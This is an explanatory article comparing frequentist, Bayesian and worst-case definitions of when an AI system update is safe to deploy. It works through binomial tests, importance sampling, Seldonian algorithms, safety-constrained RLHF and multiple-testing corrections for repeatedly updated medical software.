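# When is an AI update safe? Frequentist, Bayesian and worst-case definitions compared

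## Three meanings of "this update is safe"

An AI update replaces a deployed AI system with a changed version. For example, a company might retrain its chatbot on newer conversations, or a hospital might install a new release of the software that analyzes its scans. Before deploying the new version, someone has to decide whether the change is safe, usually from limited evidence, perhaps a few hundred tests and some records of how the old version behaved.

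Statisticians and AI researchers use "safe" in three senses when they describe an AI update. In the frequentist sense, an update is safe when it has passed a test that rarely passes bad updates. In the Bayesian sense, it is safe when it is probably acceptable, given the test results and what people had reason to believe beforehand. In the worst-case sense, it is safe when it is acceptable in every situation within a stated set. An update with a given test record can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another.

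### Policies, environments and gates

A *policy* is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. A table of insulin doses and a language model are both policies. The *baseline*, π₀, is the policy now in use, and the *candidate*, π₁, is the proposed replacement. Their performance depends on the environment M, such as which requests users send, how patients respond to a dose, or what other drivers do. J(π, M) is the average result of running policy π in environment M, and higher values are better. In practice nobody knows M, so the developer can't calculate J for both policies and pick the better one, and has only data D, such as test results or logs of the baseline in use.

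A *gate* is the procedure that turns D into a decision to accept or reject the candidate. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a simple gate for a self-driving controller. The candidate replaces the current policy if a cautious, low estimate of its performance is higher than the current policy's measured performance. Otherwise the current policy stays. Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, built a gate of this kind for an orchestrator, a controller that decides which of several language-model agents works next and which earlier outputs that agent may read. They train several candidate orchestrators, collect fresh runs under the old one, and use those runs to compute a lower bound on J(π₁, M) − J(π₀, M) for each candidate. The candidate with the highest bound replaces the old orchestrator if that bound is above zero. Otherwise training stops and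 the old orchestrator stays.

A *false acceptance* is the acceptance of a candidate that does not meet the safety requirement. A gate that rejects everything never commits one, so a low rate of false acceptances is useful only if the gate also accepts good candidates. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) describes learning algorithms that can return "No Solution Found" when there is too little data, and notes that this suits cases where an existing policy can stay in use in the meantime. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that can abstain on individual cases, such as a single patient or customer, and leave them to a default or an expert.

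### Better than the baseline, or below a limit of harm

A gate also needs a requirement to check. Two common kinds are a comparison with the current system and a fixed limit. Thomas and colleagues give an example of each. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, a new insulin policy must not make dangerously low blood sugar more common than it is under the current policy. In a study of 43,303 students, a program that predicts university grades must keep its average errors for men and for women within 0.05 of each other, regardless of how any earlier program performed.

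An update can meet one kind of requirement and miss the other. Suppose the baseline fails 8% of its tasks and the fixed limit is 5%. A candidate that fails 6% improves on the baseline but exceeds the limit. If the baseline fails only 1%, a candidate that fails 2% stays within the limit but doubles the number of failures. Each candidate that is adopted also becomes the baseline for the next comparison, while the fixed limit stays the same.

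One piece of notation covers both. Let s(M) be the candidate's surplus in environment M, the amount by which it exceeds what the requirement demands:

- against the baseline, s(M) = J(π₁, M) − J(π₀, M) + ζ
- against a fixed limit, s(M) = J(π₁, M) − L

Here L is the lowest acceptable performance, and ζ (zeta) is the loss that the gate allows, which may be zero. Medical statisticians call ζ a non-inferiority margin. The candidate is acceptable in M when s(M) is at least zero. The three meanings of "safe" differ in how they handle M being unknown.

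### What is random and what is fixed

The frequentist definition is a *high-probability guarantee*, and it is a statement about the gate:

P_D(gate accepts | M) ≤ δ, for every M in which s(M) < 0.

If the candidate is unsafe in the true environment, whatever that environment is, the gate accepts it with probability at most δ, a small number such as 0.05. The subscript shows that the data vary, while the environment is unknown but fixed. The probability is the share of imagined repetitions of the whole test in which the gate would accept the unsafe candidate, not the chance that this particular candidate is unsafe. Thomas and colleagues insist that a given solution either is safe or is not, so its probability of being safe can only be 0 or 1.

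Gates usually provide this guarantee with a *confidence bound*. A lower confidence bound at level 1 − δ is a number computed from the data that is at or below the true value in at least 1 − δ of repetitions. The gate accepts a candidate only when the lower bound on s(M) is above zero. An unsafe candidate has a true s(M) below zero, so the gate can accept it only if the bound exceeds the true value, which happens in at most δ of repetitions.

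The argument requires data that were not used to choose the candidate. Thomas and colleagues show that if an algorithm picks, from N candidates, one that the data seem to support as safe, the probability that it is unsafe can be as high as N × δ. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, that probability can reach 1, which leaves no protection. The same problem arises over a long series of updates, each with its own test, because the family-wise error rate grows as the tests accumulate.

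The Bayesian definition starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over environments that expresses what the developer knew before the test. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each environment by the probability of the observed data in that environment and rescales the results to add up to one. The outcome is the *posterior*, and the *posterior guarantee* is a statement about the candidate:

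P_M(s(M) ≥ 0 | D) ≥ 1 − δ.

Under the Bayesian definition, the data are fixed and the environment is random, in the sense that we are uncertain about it. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) distinguish a Bayesian guarantee, which is conditional on the dataset D, from a frequentist one, which is conditional on the true environment. Because the Bayesian guarantee is conditional on D, it still holds if the developer looked at D before choosing the candidate, provided that the prior is right.

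Researchers have used posterior guarantees both with fixed requirements and with requirements relative to a baseline. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) computes the posterior probability that a policy's success rate exceeds a fixed required rate. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche and Trichelair, 2017) starts from the rule that the new policy must, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, be no more than ζ worse than the baseline. A policy can improve the average outcome while making some groups of people worse off, so *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (2023) caps the posterior probability that a randomly selected group does worse than under the baseline.

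The worst-case definition has no probability in it:

s(M) ≥ 0, for every M in U.

U is the *uncertainty set*, the environments that the developer treats as possible. The developer assigns them no probabilities and treats them all equally, so rejects an update that fails in even one. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) look for a policy that does at least as well as the baseline in every environment in the set. Such a policy is safe in the real world if the real environment is in the set.

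A larger set makes it easier to believe that the set contains the truth, but it also makes every candidate update harder to accept. Thomas and colleagues object that most methods that rely on such a set perform poorly unless the user can name a small set that contains the truth with high probability, which requires detailed knowledge of the problem. Some developers build the set from data, which reintroduces a probability of error because the resulting set may exclude the truth.

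### Four failures in 200 tests

Suppose a fixed limit allows the system to fail at most 5% of its tasks. The candidate fails 4 of 200 test tasks, an observed rate of 2%. Let θ be its true failure rate, the rate over an endless supply of tasks like these.

A frequentist gate accepts an update if an unsafe candidate would rarely do this well. The hardest unsafe candidate to catch is one with θ at the limit, here 0.05. Summing the binomial probabilities for 0 to 4 failures gives it a 0.026 probability of failing at most 4 of 200 independent tests. This is the p-value of the exact one-sided test, and it is below the 0.05 significance level, so the gate accepts. The matching confidence bound gives the same decision, since the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% upper bound on θ is about 4.5%, which is under the limit.

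Many evaluations of language models use a shortcut based on the normal distribution instead. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated such evaluations and found that with 100 questions the shortcut's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model makes no errors, the shortcut's interval shrinks to a single point, as if the tests had proved the model perfect. Bowyer and colleagues also find the exact method too cautious for everyday use and prefer two alternatives, one of them Bayesian. But when a gate must keep false acceptances below a stated limit, too much caution is better than too little.

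A Bayesian gate needs a prior for θ, usually a Beta distribution. After the tests, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + failures, b + successes). A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 4 failures and 196 successes, it becomes Beta(5, 197), which gives a probability of 0.974 that θ is below 5%. A gate that requires a posterior probability of 0.95 therefore accepts the update.

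The two calculations are closely related in this simple case, where 0.974 equals 1 − 0.026, but they give different kinds of probability. The first, 0.026, is the probability of such good results if θ is 5%, and the second, 0.974, is the probability that θ is below 5% given the results. A different prior changes only the second. Suppose that similar candidates have tended to fail about one task in ten, and that the developer expresses this as Beta(5, 45), which has a mean of 10%. The posterior is then Beta(9, 241), the probability that θ is below 5% is 0.88, and the same gate rejects the candidate.

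Before the tests, the sceptical prior, Beta(5, 45), gives the candidate about a 10% chance of meeting the limit, twice what the uniform prior gives. It is still the more sceptical of the two because it puts much of its weight on failure rates just above the limit, such as 6% or 7%, where 4 failures in 200 would be unusual but quite possible. The uniform prior spreads most of its weight over much higher rates, such as 30% or 70%, which that result rules out.

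### Calibration

A stated error rate or probability is *calibrated* when it matches the frequency of actual errors. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) formally sets out how this requirement differs between a test and a posterior. A test with δ = 0.05 must err at most 5% of the time at each unsafe value of θ. A posterior only has to be right on average over values of θ drawn from the true prior, so about 97% of the candidates it rates 97% likely to be safe should be safe.

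*Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check this by simulation. The analyst repeatedly draws a true value from the prior, generates data from it and computes the posterior interval, then counts how often the intervals contain the true value. Exact posteriors pass by construction, and the check detected a posterior that Cai and colleagues had deliberately made three times too narrow. The check can find errors in the computation, but it cannot show that the prior is wrong, because it draws the true values from that same prior.

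Liu and colleagues prove that, if the model of the data is correct, calibration at every fixed truth implies calibration on average under any prior, because an error rate that never exceeds δ cannot average more than δ. The converse fails, and the 200-test example shows by how much. Each gate sets a maximum number of failures. The last row of the table adds an optimistic prior, Beta(1, 49), with a mean of 2%.

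| Gate | Most failures it accepts in 200 tests | Chance of accepting a candidate with θ just over 5% | Chance of accepting a candidate with θ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test, δ = 0.05 | 4 | 2.6% | 63% |
| Posterior at least 0.95, uniform prior | 4 | 2.6% | 63% |
| Posterior at least 0.95, Beta(5, 45) | 2 | 0.2% | 24% |
| Posterior at least 0.95, Beta(1, 49) | 6 | 12% | 89% |

The optimistic gate accepts a candidate only when the posterior probability that it is within the limit is at least 95%, yet it accepts about one in eight of the candidates just over the limit. This would be fine if candidates really came from Beta(1, 49), because few would be that bad. If they did not, the 95% is wrong, and Liu and colleagues note that analysts seldom have a reliable way to find out. They recommend adjusting Bayesian methods until they also hold at every fixed true value, at least when the prior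 was chosen for convenience and nobody believes it. *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) quotes the statistician Donald Rubin, who argued in 1984 that people who analyse real data should reason as Bayesians and then check their probabilities against how often events actually happen. The practical version, in *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular* (2011), is that 95% credibility intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals, should cover the truth in 95% of repeated samples.

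Calibration at every fixed truth limits the share of unsafe candidates that get accepted. It does not limit the share of accepted candidates that are unsafe, though many people assume it does. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 candidates, of which 950 are unsafe, failing just over 5% of tasks, and 50 are safe, failing 2%. The exact test passes about 25 of the unsafe ones and 31 of the safe ones, so nearly half of the accepted updates are unsafe even though the calibration guarantee holds. A posterior gate whose prior matched this supply would keep that share under 5%, but to do so it would accept only candidates with no failures, which would pass about one of the 50 safe ones.

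### When the mix of tasks can change

So far we have assumed that real use resembles the 200 test tasks. Now suppose that 40 of them were hard and 160 routine, and that all 4 failures were on hard tasks. The candidate then failed 10% of the hard tasks and none of the routine ones. If a share h of the tasks in real use are hard, the candidate's estimated failure rate is 0.10 × h. In the test set h was 20%, which gives the overall failure rate of 2%.

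The developer does not know h and assumes only that it lies between 10% and 60%, a range called the uncertainty set. The estimated failure rate runs from 1% to 6% across this range, and the worst-case gate rejects the candidate because 6% is over the limit. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) studies a more general form of this calculation, which finds the worst performance over all subpopulations of a given size. The motivation is that models do worse when the people or tasks in operation differ from those in training. The 6% may be too low, because it ignores the sampling error in the observed 10% failure rate (4 failures in 40). The exact 95% upper bound on that rate is about 21%, which would put the worst case near 13%.

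The same 200 results led to two acceptances and two rejections, which don't contradict each other because each verdict has its own conditions. The p-value of 0.026 is correct whatever anyone believed beforehand, and it applies to the mix of tasks in the test. The posterior probabilities of 0.974 and 0.88 both follow correctly from their priors. Two developers who hold those priors agree about what the tests showed but disagree about which failure rates were plausible before testing. A candidate can fail 2% of one mix of tasks and 6% of another, and the worst-case figure of 6% applies to a mix with 60% hard tasks, which the other three calculations don't cover.

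The conditions also determine which further evidence would change a verdict. If the developer doubles the test and sees the same pattern, 8 failures in 400, the posterior probability under the sceptical prior rises from 0.88 to 0.99 and the update passes that gate. The worst-case estimate stays at 6%, however many such tests the developer runs. If usage logs established that hard tasks never make up more than half of real use, that estimate would fall to the 5% limit and the update would pass the worst-case gate. It would still fail the gate with the sceptical prior if the developer had only the original 200 tests.

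## High-confidence policy improvement: testing a candidate on the old policy's data

The 200-task example assumed that the developer could run the candidate and count its failures. But running an untested candidate can cause the harm that the gate should prevent. A bad insulin policy, for example, would harm patients during the test. The old policy has usually left a log of its actions and their outcomes, and *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to run a frequentist gate on such a log alone. The user picks a performance floor, ρ₋, and an error rate, δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy whose true performance is below ρ₋ is then at most δ. The floor is usually an estimate of the old policy's performance, so that the gate approves only improvements.

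### Choosing one candidate

The log consists of *trajectories*. A trajectory lists the situation, action and reward at each step of one episode, such as all of one visitor's visits to a website. Its *return*, R, is the total reward, usually with less weight on later rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy's performance is its average return.

Thomas and colleagues put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and four fifths in a test set. The algorithm uses the training set to choose a single candidate policy, then tests that policy once on the test set. Because the test data are not used to choose the candidate, the N × δ problem described earlier does not arise.

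For each policy it considers, the search algorithm uses the training set to predict the lower bound that the larger test set would give. Among the policies it expects to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. With little data, this search tends to find policies that look excellent in training but fail the test. To counter this, the algorithm can consider only mixtures of the old policy and a new one, with a mixing weight α chosen by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and checking on the rest). With α = 0.5, if the old policy takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. A poor search leads to missed improvements but not to extra false acceptances, because it doesn't use the test set.

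### Importance sampling

The test set shows how the old policy performed, while the gate needs to know how the candidate would have performed. *Importance sampling* closes the gap by giving more weight to the trajectories that the candidate would have produced more often. For a trajectory with actions a₁, …, a_T in situations s₁, …, s_T, the weighted return is

X = R × [π₁(a₁|s₁) / π₀(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π₁(a_T|s_T) / π₀(a_T|s_T)]

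where π(a|s) is the probability that policy π takes action a in situation s.

Suppose a website offers each visitor either a discount or the standard price on each of two visits. The old policy offers the discount with probability 0.5 on the first visit and 0.25 on the second. The candidate would offer it with probability 0.6 on the first and 0.75 on the second. A visitor who got the discount twice has a weight of (0.6 / 0.5) × (0.75 / 0.25) = 1.2 × 3 = 3.6.

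| Offers shown | Probability under old policy | Probability under candidate | Weight | Average return | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount, discount | 0.125 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.88 |
| Discount, standard | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Standard, discount | 0.125 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| Standard, standard | 0.375 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The old policy earns 0.375 on average. The weighted returns average 0.565 over visitors under the old policy, exactly what the candidate would earn if the website ran it. The estimate is unbiased but noisy. Visitors who got two discounts make up one eighth of the log but contribute 64% of the estimate, and their weighted return of 2.88 is far above the highest return any real visitor can have.

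The noise grows quickly with trajectory length. If the candidate is 1.5 times as likely as the old policy to take the logged action at every step, the weight is about 58 after 10 steps and more than 3,000 after 20. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) review several years of such work at Adobe in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*. They mostly use a version that weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point, which reduces the noise and leaves the estimate unbiased. A click on the first visit, for example, gets a weight of 1.2 instead of 3.6.

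The method also needs an old policy that acts partly at random, with known probabilities. If the old policy never offered a discount, the log has no information about discounts. The estimate for a candidate that offers them is then too low, at least when returns can't be negative, so the gate errs toward rejection. Theocharous and colleagues had data from two banks' websites, where about 20,000 of 200,000 visits and 250,000 of 4 million received random offers. They also found that a candidate is easier to evaluate the closer it is to the policy that produced the log. The gate is therefore more likely to approve small changes than large ones, even if the large ones are better.

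### Three lower bounds

The average weighted return in the test set estimates the candidate's performance. The gate computes a lower confidence bound on that performance and accepts the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋. Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to compute the bound.

A *concentration inequality* limits how far an average of independent values can stray from the true mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. Such inequalities become weak when single values can be huge, so the method cuts every weighted return above a cap c down to c. Capping can only lower the average, which means that a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With n capped values that have average m and standard deviation s, the bound is

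m − s × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The algorithm uses a twentieth of the test data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

*Student's t-test* uses no cap and gives the bound m − t × s/√n, where t is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. This is correct if the average is normally distributed, which is roughly true of large samples. The *bootstrap* treats the observed data as if they were the whole distribution. It draws 2,000 new samples from the data, with replacement, computes the average of each, and takes a value near the low end of those averages as the bound. The variant used here (BCa) corrects for bias and skew.

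Whether the gate accepts a candidate can depend on which bound it uses. Suppose the test set contains 200 visitors who match the table above exactly, so that the average is 0.565 and the standard deviation is 0.92. With δ = 0.05, the t-test bound is 0.46, which is above the old policy's 0.375, so the gate accepts the candidate. The concentration bound is 0.26, so a gate that uses it rejects the candidate. Fewer than 70 such visitors would be enough for acceptance with the t-test, compared with about 400 with the concentration inequality.

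Thomas and colleagues tested how often each 95% bound is wrong by running 100,000 trials on simulated data. The data had a heavy upper tail, as weighted returns do. The last column of the table comes from their reinforcement-learning experiments.

| Bound | Does the stated error rate hold? | Errors in the simulation (5% allowed) | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | Exactly | None | Most: improved the Mountain Car policy with 900 trajectories, or 400 with cross-validation |
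| t-test | Approximately | Well below 5% in small samples, close to 5% in large ones | In between |
| Bootstrap | Approximately | About 5% at every sample size | Least: some improvements with as few as 50 trajectories |

The t-test is cautious here because the skew is toward large values. A sample that happens to include several huge values has an average that is too high, but its large standard deviation pulls the lower bound back down.

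*CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) defines *calibration error* as the absolute difference between the stated and actual error rates. By that measure the concentration inequality is the worst of the three, since its stated rate is 5% and its actual rate is roughly zero. The excess caution harms no users, but it makes the gate reject many good candidates that a better calibrated bound would accept.

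Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "safe" if its guarantee holds exactly and "semi-safe" if it relies on a false but reasonable assumption, such as a normally distributed average. Even the exact guarantee assumes that the environment stays as it was when the data was logged. They note that this assumption may be less accurate than the normal approximation, and that advertisers often retrain their policies every day because customers' behavior keeps changing. Under those conditions, using the concentration inequality requires much more data, and the guarantee still isn't exact.

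### The experiments, and what happens over many updates

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid maze, on Mountain Car (a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley) and on a simulation of targeted advertising built from a Fortune 20 company's data. They set δ to 0.05 and ρ₋ to the measured performance of the initial policy. In Mountain Car, all three bounds led to an optimal policy with 5,000 trajectories. With only 50 trajectories, no policy change passed the test based on the concentration inequality.

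They also ran the procedure repeatedly and called this version Daedalus. Each round collects new trajectories with the best policy approved so far, adds a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, and tests a new candidate. Repeated updates used the data better than a single large update because better policies produce trajectories that contain more information about good behavior. With 200 Mountain Car trajectories and either of the approximate bounds, one update reached an average return of about 0.6, and repeated updates reached between 0.7 and 0.86.

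The gates wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases in Mountain Car and never in the other two problems. That is far below the 5% allowed, though the advertising results come from only ten runs.

The guarantee covers each round separately. Thomas and colleagues state that the chance of at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most min{1, 2δ}, but this looks like a slip, since adding up the error probabilities gives a bound of kδ. At δ = 0.05, that bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

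The experiments also use a variant, Daedalus2, that the proof does not cover. Daedalus discards its test data whenever it adopts a new policy, but Daedalus2 keeps them. Old test results therefore influence which policy runs next, which data come in and which candidate the search proposes. The same data are then part of that candidate's test set, which biases the test. Thomas and colleagues expect this bias to be small compared with the benefit of a growing test set, and the low error rates are consistent with that expectation. An auditor could check the arithmetic of the final bound from the log, but would need the history of earlier tests to know whether the test data had already influenced the choice of candidate.

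The floor ρ₋ is an estimate, so the initial policy's true performance may be higher, and a candidate can clear the floor and still be worse than the policy it replaces. Cho and colleagues criticize the method for ignoring this uncertainty and instead bound the difference between the two policies, which corresponds to the surplus s(M) used earlier. In the repeated version, ρ₋ also stays at the initial policy's level unless the user raises it. After several good updates, the test would accept a policy that is much worse than the current one, as long as it beats the first.

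### Constraints that the user chooses

High-confidence policy improvement guards against one kind of harm, a fall in average return. An insulin policy can improve average blood sugar and still cause more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), generalize the method so that users can say what they want to avoid. They call algorithms of this kind *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behavior, g, which is at most zero when behavior is acceptable, and an error rate δ. The algorithm a, given data D, must satisfy

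Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

If g is the floor ρ₋ minus the policy's performance, this is the 2015 guarantee. The steps are also the same: choose a candidate using one part of the data, compute a bound on g from the other part, and return either the candidate or "No Solution Found".

The user only needs to recognize bad behavior in a record, for instance by marking each day on which a patient's blood sugar fell too low, and does not need to know how any policy would score on g. The algorithm's designer has to turn these marks into a valid bound. The user can only choose a g that can be estimated from the data, and Thomas and colleagues say the framework does not address harms the user never thought of.

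The more common approach is to subtract a penalty for bad behavior from the objective. In the diabetes simulation, an ordinary algorithm with such a penalty often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of simulated data. One problem with the common approach is that nobody knows how large to make the penalty. In an artificial hiring example, Thomas and colleagues found that a penalty weight of about 4.9 kept the average gap between two groups' prediction errors below 0.1. They could find that weight only by generating 1,000 fresh datasets, which a real user could not do. A user of the Seldonian version would enter the 0.1 limit directly.

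They also predicted whether students' grades would exceed a threshold, under five definitions of fairness. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one definition, while the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five.

A user can impose several constraints at once without raising the rate of false acceptances, whereas testing several candidates raises it. To be accepted, a candidate must pass the test for every constraint, including any it violates, and it passes the test for a violated constraint with probability at most δ.

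### Testing several candidates at once

If the search chooses a single candidate using a fifth of the data, and those data are noisy, it may propose a policy that fails the test when a slightly different one would have passed. Cho and colleagues therefore test several candidates and correct for the multiple tests. They study threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff, as when a hospital refers all patients above a certain risk level.

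The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of candidates. With five candidates and δ = 0.05, each must pass at the 1% level, so the bound lies 2.33 standard errors below the estimate instead of 1.65. But policies with nearby cutoffs treat almost the same people, so their estimates tend to be wrong together, and the correction is stricter than necessary. CSPI-MT estimates how the candidates' errors move together, then simulates 10,000 sets of errors to find the smallest adequate margin. Its guarantee is *asymptotic*, meaning that it holds in the limit as the sample grows.

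Cho and colleagues checked the error rate on simulated data in which treatment harmed everyone slightly and the baseline treated nobody, so any change was a mistake. Adopting the cutoff with the highest estimated gain was wrong more than 80% of the time. Their method's error rate stayed below every limit they specified. On two simulated problems where improvements existed, their method approved a change more than twice as often as the 2015 method with a t-test, at an error rate of 5%. On data from a French experiment with job-search counseling, it approved a change about 50% more often.

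In the same experiments, the 2015 method with a concentration inequality never found an improvement. The comparison is a little unfair because Cho and colleagues replaced the method's original capped bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range of possible values and ignores how much the data vary.

A good candidate is also more likely to pass if it departs less from the baseline. Sawarni and colleagues build a policy that can abstain on individual cases. They find a group of policies that all look nearly optimal on the training data, and their policy abstains wherever the group disagrees. To make a deployable candidate, they use the baseline's decision wherever the policy abstains. The candidate then differs from the baseline only where the evidence is fairly clear, so the difference between them is easier to estimate. (SPIBB, covered later, also falls back on the baseline where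 data are scarce.) A small bonus for abstaining controls how cautious the policy is. They try five values of the bonus, test the resulting candidates one after another at the 1% level, and adopt the first that passes.

Sawarni and colleagues report an error rate at or below the promised 0.05 across more than 2,000 simulated repetitions. With about 1,000 or more data points, their method found improvements more often than either version of the 2015 method they tried. With 500 or fewer, testing only the candidate policy with the highest estimated value worked better.

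### Language models

A response from a language model can be hundreds of steps long, so importance weights over a whole response would be too noisy to be useful. But a developer can usually let the new model answer stored prompts in private, where a bad answer harms nobody. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the Seldonian structure but replace importance sampling with fresh responses. They train one model to score how helpful a response is and another, the *cost model*, to score how harmful it is. They fine-tune a language model to be helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average harm score below a limit. The new model then answers held-out prompts, and the gate accepts it if the upper bound on its average harm score from a t-test is within the limit.

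In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and δ = 0.1, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. Zero errors in 30 trials is just enough to rule out a true error rate above 10% with 95% confidence. However, all 30 candidates were safe by the cost model's standard and passed the gate, so the trials are evidence that the training works but show almost nothing about whether the gate would reject an unsafe candidate. In a separate comparison with only one trial at each of five cost limits, the new method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a final test, missed the two strictest.

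The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, which are only loosely tied to real harm. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on pairs of responses, labeled by which is more harmful. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged, so the labels do not determine which score corresponds to acceptable behavior. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, but the new method omits them, so an average cost below zero has no fixed meaning in terms of harm.

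The t-test is also less trustworthy here than in the 2015 experiments, where rare huge values made a lower bound on performance too cautious. An upper bound on harm can be too low if the test misses rare harmful responses. If one response in 1,000 is catastrophic, a test with 200 prompts will miss it about 82% of the time, and both the average and the standard deviation will then be misleadingly small. Chittepu and colleagues mention a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids this problem if harm scores have a known maximum. They also assume that prompts in deployment resemble those in the test, though they acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to get around a model's defenses.

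*StepCOPS* (2026) addresses the weakness of averages by certifying a lower bound on the low end of a language model's scores. It uses an exact binomial test, like the one in the 200-task example, so it needs no normal approximation. To choose among K candidates it uses Holm's procedure, which tests the strongest result at level δ/K, then the next at δ/(K − 1), and so on until one fails. Holm's procedure certifies at least as much as Bonferroni's correction at the same family-wise error rate. When there are too few prompts or too many candidates, the method abstains. The scores come from a fixed jury of automatic judges, and *StepCOPS* states that its certificate applies to those scores and not to true harm.

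### How many accepted updates are unsafe?

Suppose that all of these assumptions hold and that a gate really does accept unsafe candidates only 5% of the time. As in the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, the share of accepted updates that are unsafe still depends on the proportion of proposals that were safe to begin with. Let p be that proportion, and let *power* be the probability that the gate accepts a safe candidate. Then

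unsafe share of accepted updates = δ(1 − p) / [δ(1 − p) + power × p]

If the gate tests 1,000 proposals with an error rate of 5% and a power of 80%, and one proposal in ten is safe, it accepts 80 of the 100 safe candidates and 45 of the 900 unsafe ones, so 36% of the accepted updates are unsafe. If eight in ten are safe, it accepts 640 of the 800 safe candidates and 10 of the 200 unsafe ones, so only 1.5% of the accepted updates are unsafe.

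| Power of the gate | 1 in 10 proposals safe | 5 in 10 safe | 8 in 10 safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 69% | 20% | 6% |

The figures in the table assume that every unsafe candidate passes the test at the full 5% rate, which the guarantee allows. In practice, only candidates just below the requirement pass that often, and a cautious bound may let through almost no unsafe candidates.

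Thomas and colleagues do call an individual policy safe when its bound clears the floor, but they add that this describes our belief about the policy, not the policy itself. The table shows that 95% can be the wrong level of confidence for that belief. Someone who knows that one proposal in ten is safe should be only 64% confident that an accepted update is safe. That figure depends on p, which acts as a prior.

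A developer who can't improve the proposals can make the test stricter. If one proposal in ten is safe and the test has 80% power, keeping unsafe proposals below 5% of those accepted requires an error rate of about 0.5%. For an approximately normal estimate, this takes nearly twice as much test data. Some gates control the share of unsafe acceptances directly.

An outside auditor can't observe p, but can count how often the gate accepts a proposal. At most a fraction δ of all proposals are both unsafe and accepted, so in the long run the unsafe share of accepted updates is at most δ divided by the acceptance rate. With δ = 0.05, the limit is just under 8% for a gate that accepts 65% of proposals and 40% for one that accepts 12.5%. The auditor needs a record of every proposal, including rejected ones, to calculate this limit.

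## Medical software that is updated again and again

Medical software can change every month, so a gate may have to evaluate a long series of updates. ContaCT, for example, checks CT scans of the brain for a blocked large vessel and alerts a specialist when it detects a possible blockage. When it reached the US market in 2018, it flagged 87% of scans with a blockage (its *sensitivity*) and cleared 89% of scans without one (its *specificity*). The manufacturer might later want to retrain it on more scans or add data from patients' records.

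*Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) studies automatic gates that could approve changes without a new review each time. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only *locked* algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and had reviewed each new version separately. An automatic gate would form part of what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. The agency outlines such plans in *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*.

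### Twenty tests at 5%

Suppose a manufacturer submits 20 unsafe candidates, each just short of the requirement, and the gate tests each one on fresh data at the 5% level. The gate rejects all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false acceptance is 64%. With 10 unsafe candidates, it is 40%. The probability of at least one false acceptance in a series is called the *family-wise error rate*.

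If the manufacturer knew that there would be 20 updates, it could keep this rate below 5% by testing each one at 0.25%, which is Bonferroni's correction. But software has no natural last version. *Alpha-spending*, named after the usual symbol for an allowed error probability (α), works for an open-ended series. The gate starts with a total error budget, and a rule fixed in advance determines how much of it each test uses. If the first test gets half of a 5% budget, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, the total never exceeds 5%.

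The disadvantage is that later tests get very little. Under this rule the tenth test has a level of about 0.005%. To have the same 80% chance of accepting a given good candidate, it needs about 3.6 times as much data as a test at 5%, and the twentieth needs about six times as much. Slower schedules exist, but any schedule with a finite total must eventually leave almost nothing for new tests. Clinical trials use the same method on a smaller scale, to divide the level of a single test among several looks at the data as they accumulate. (E-values, covered in the next section, are another way to allow repeated looks.)

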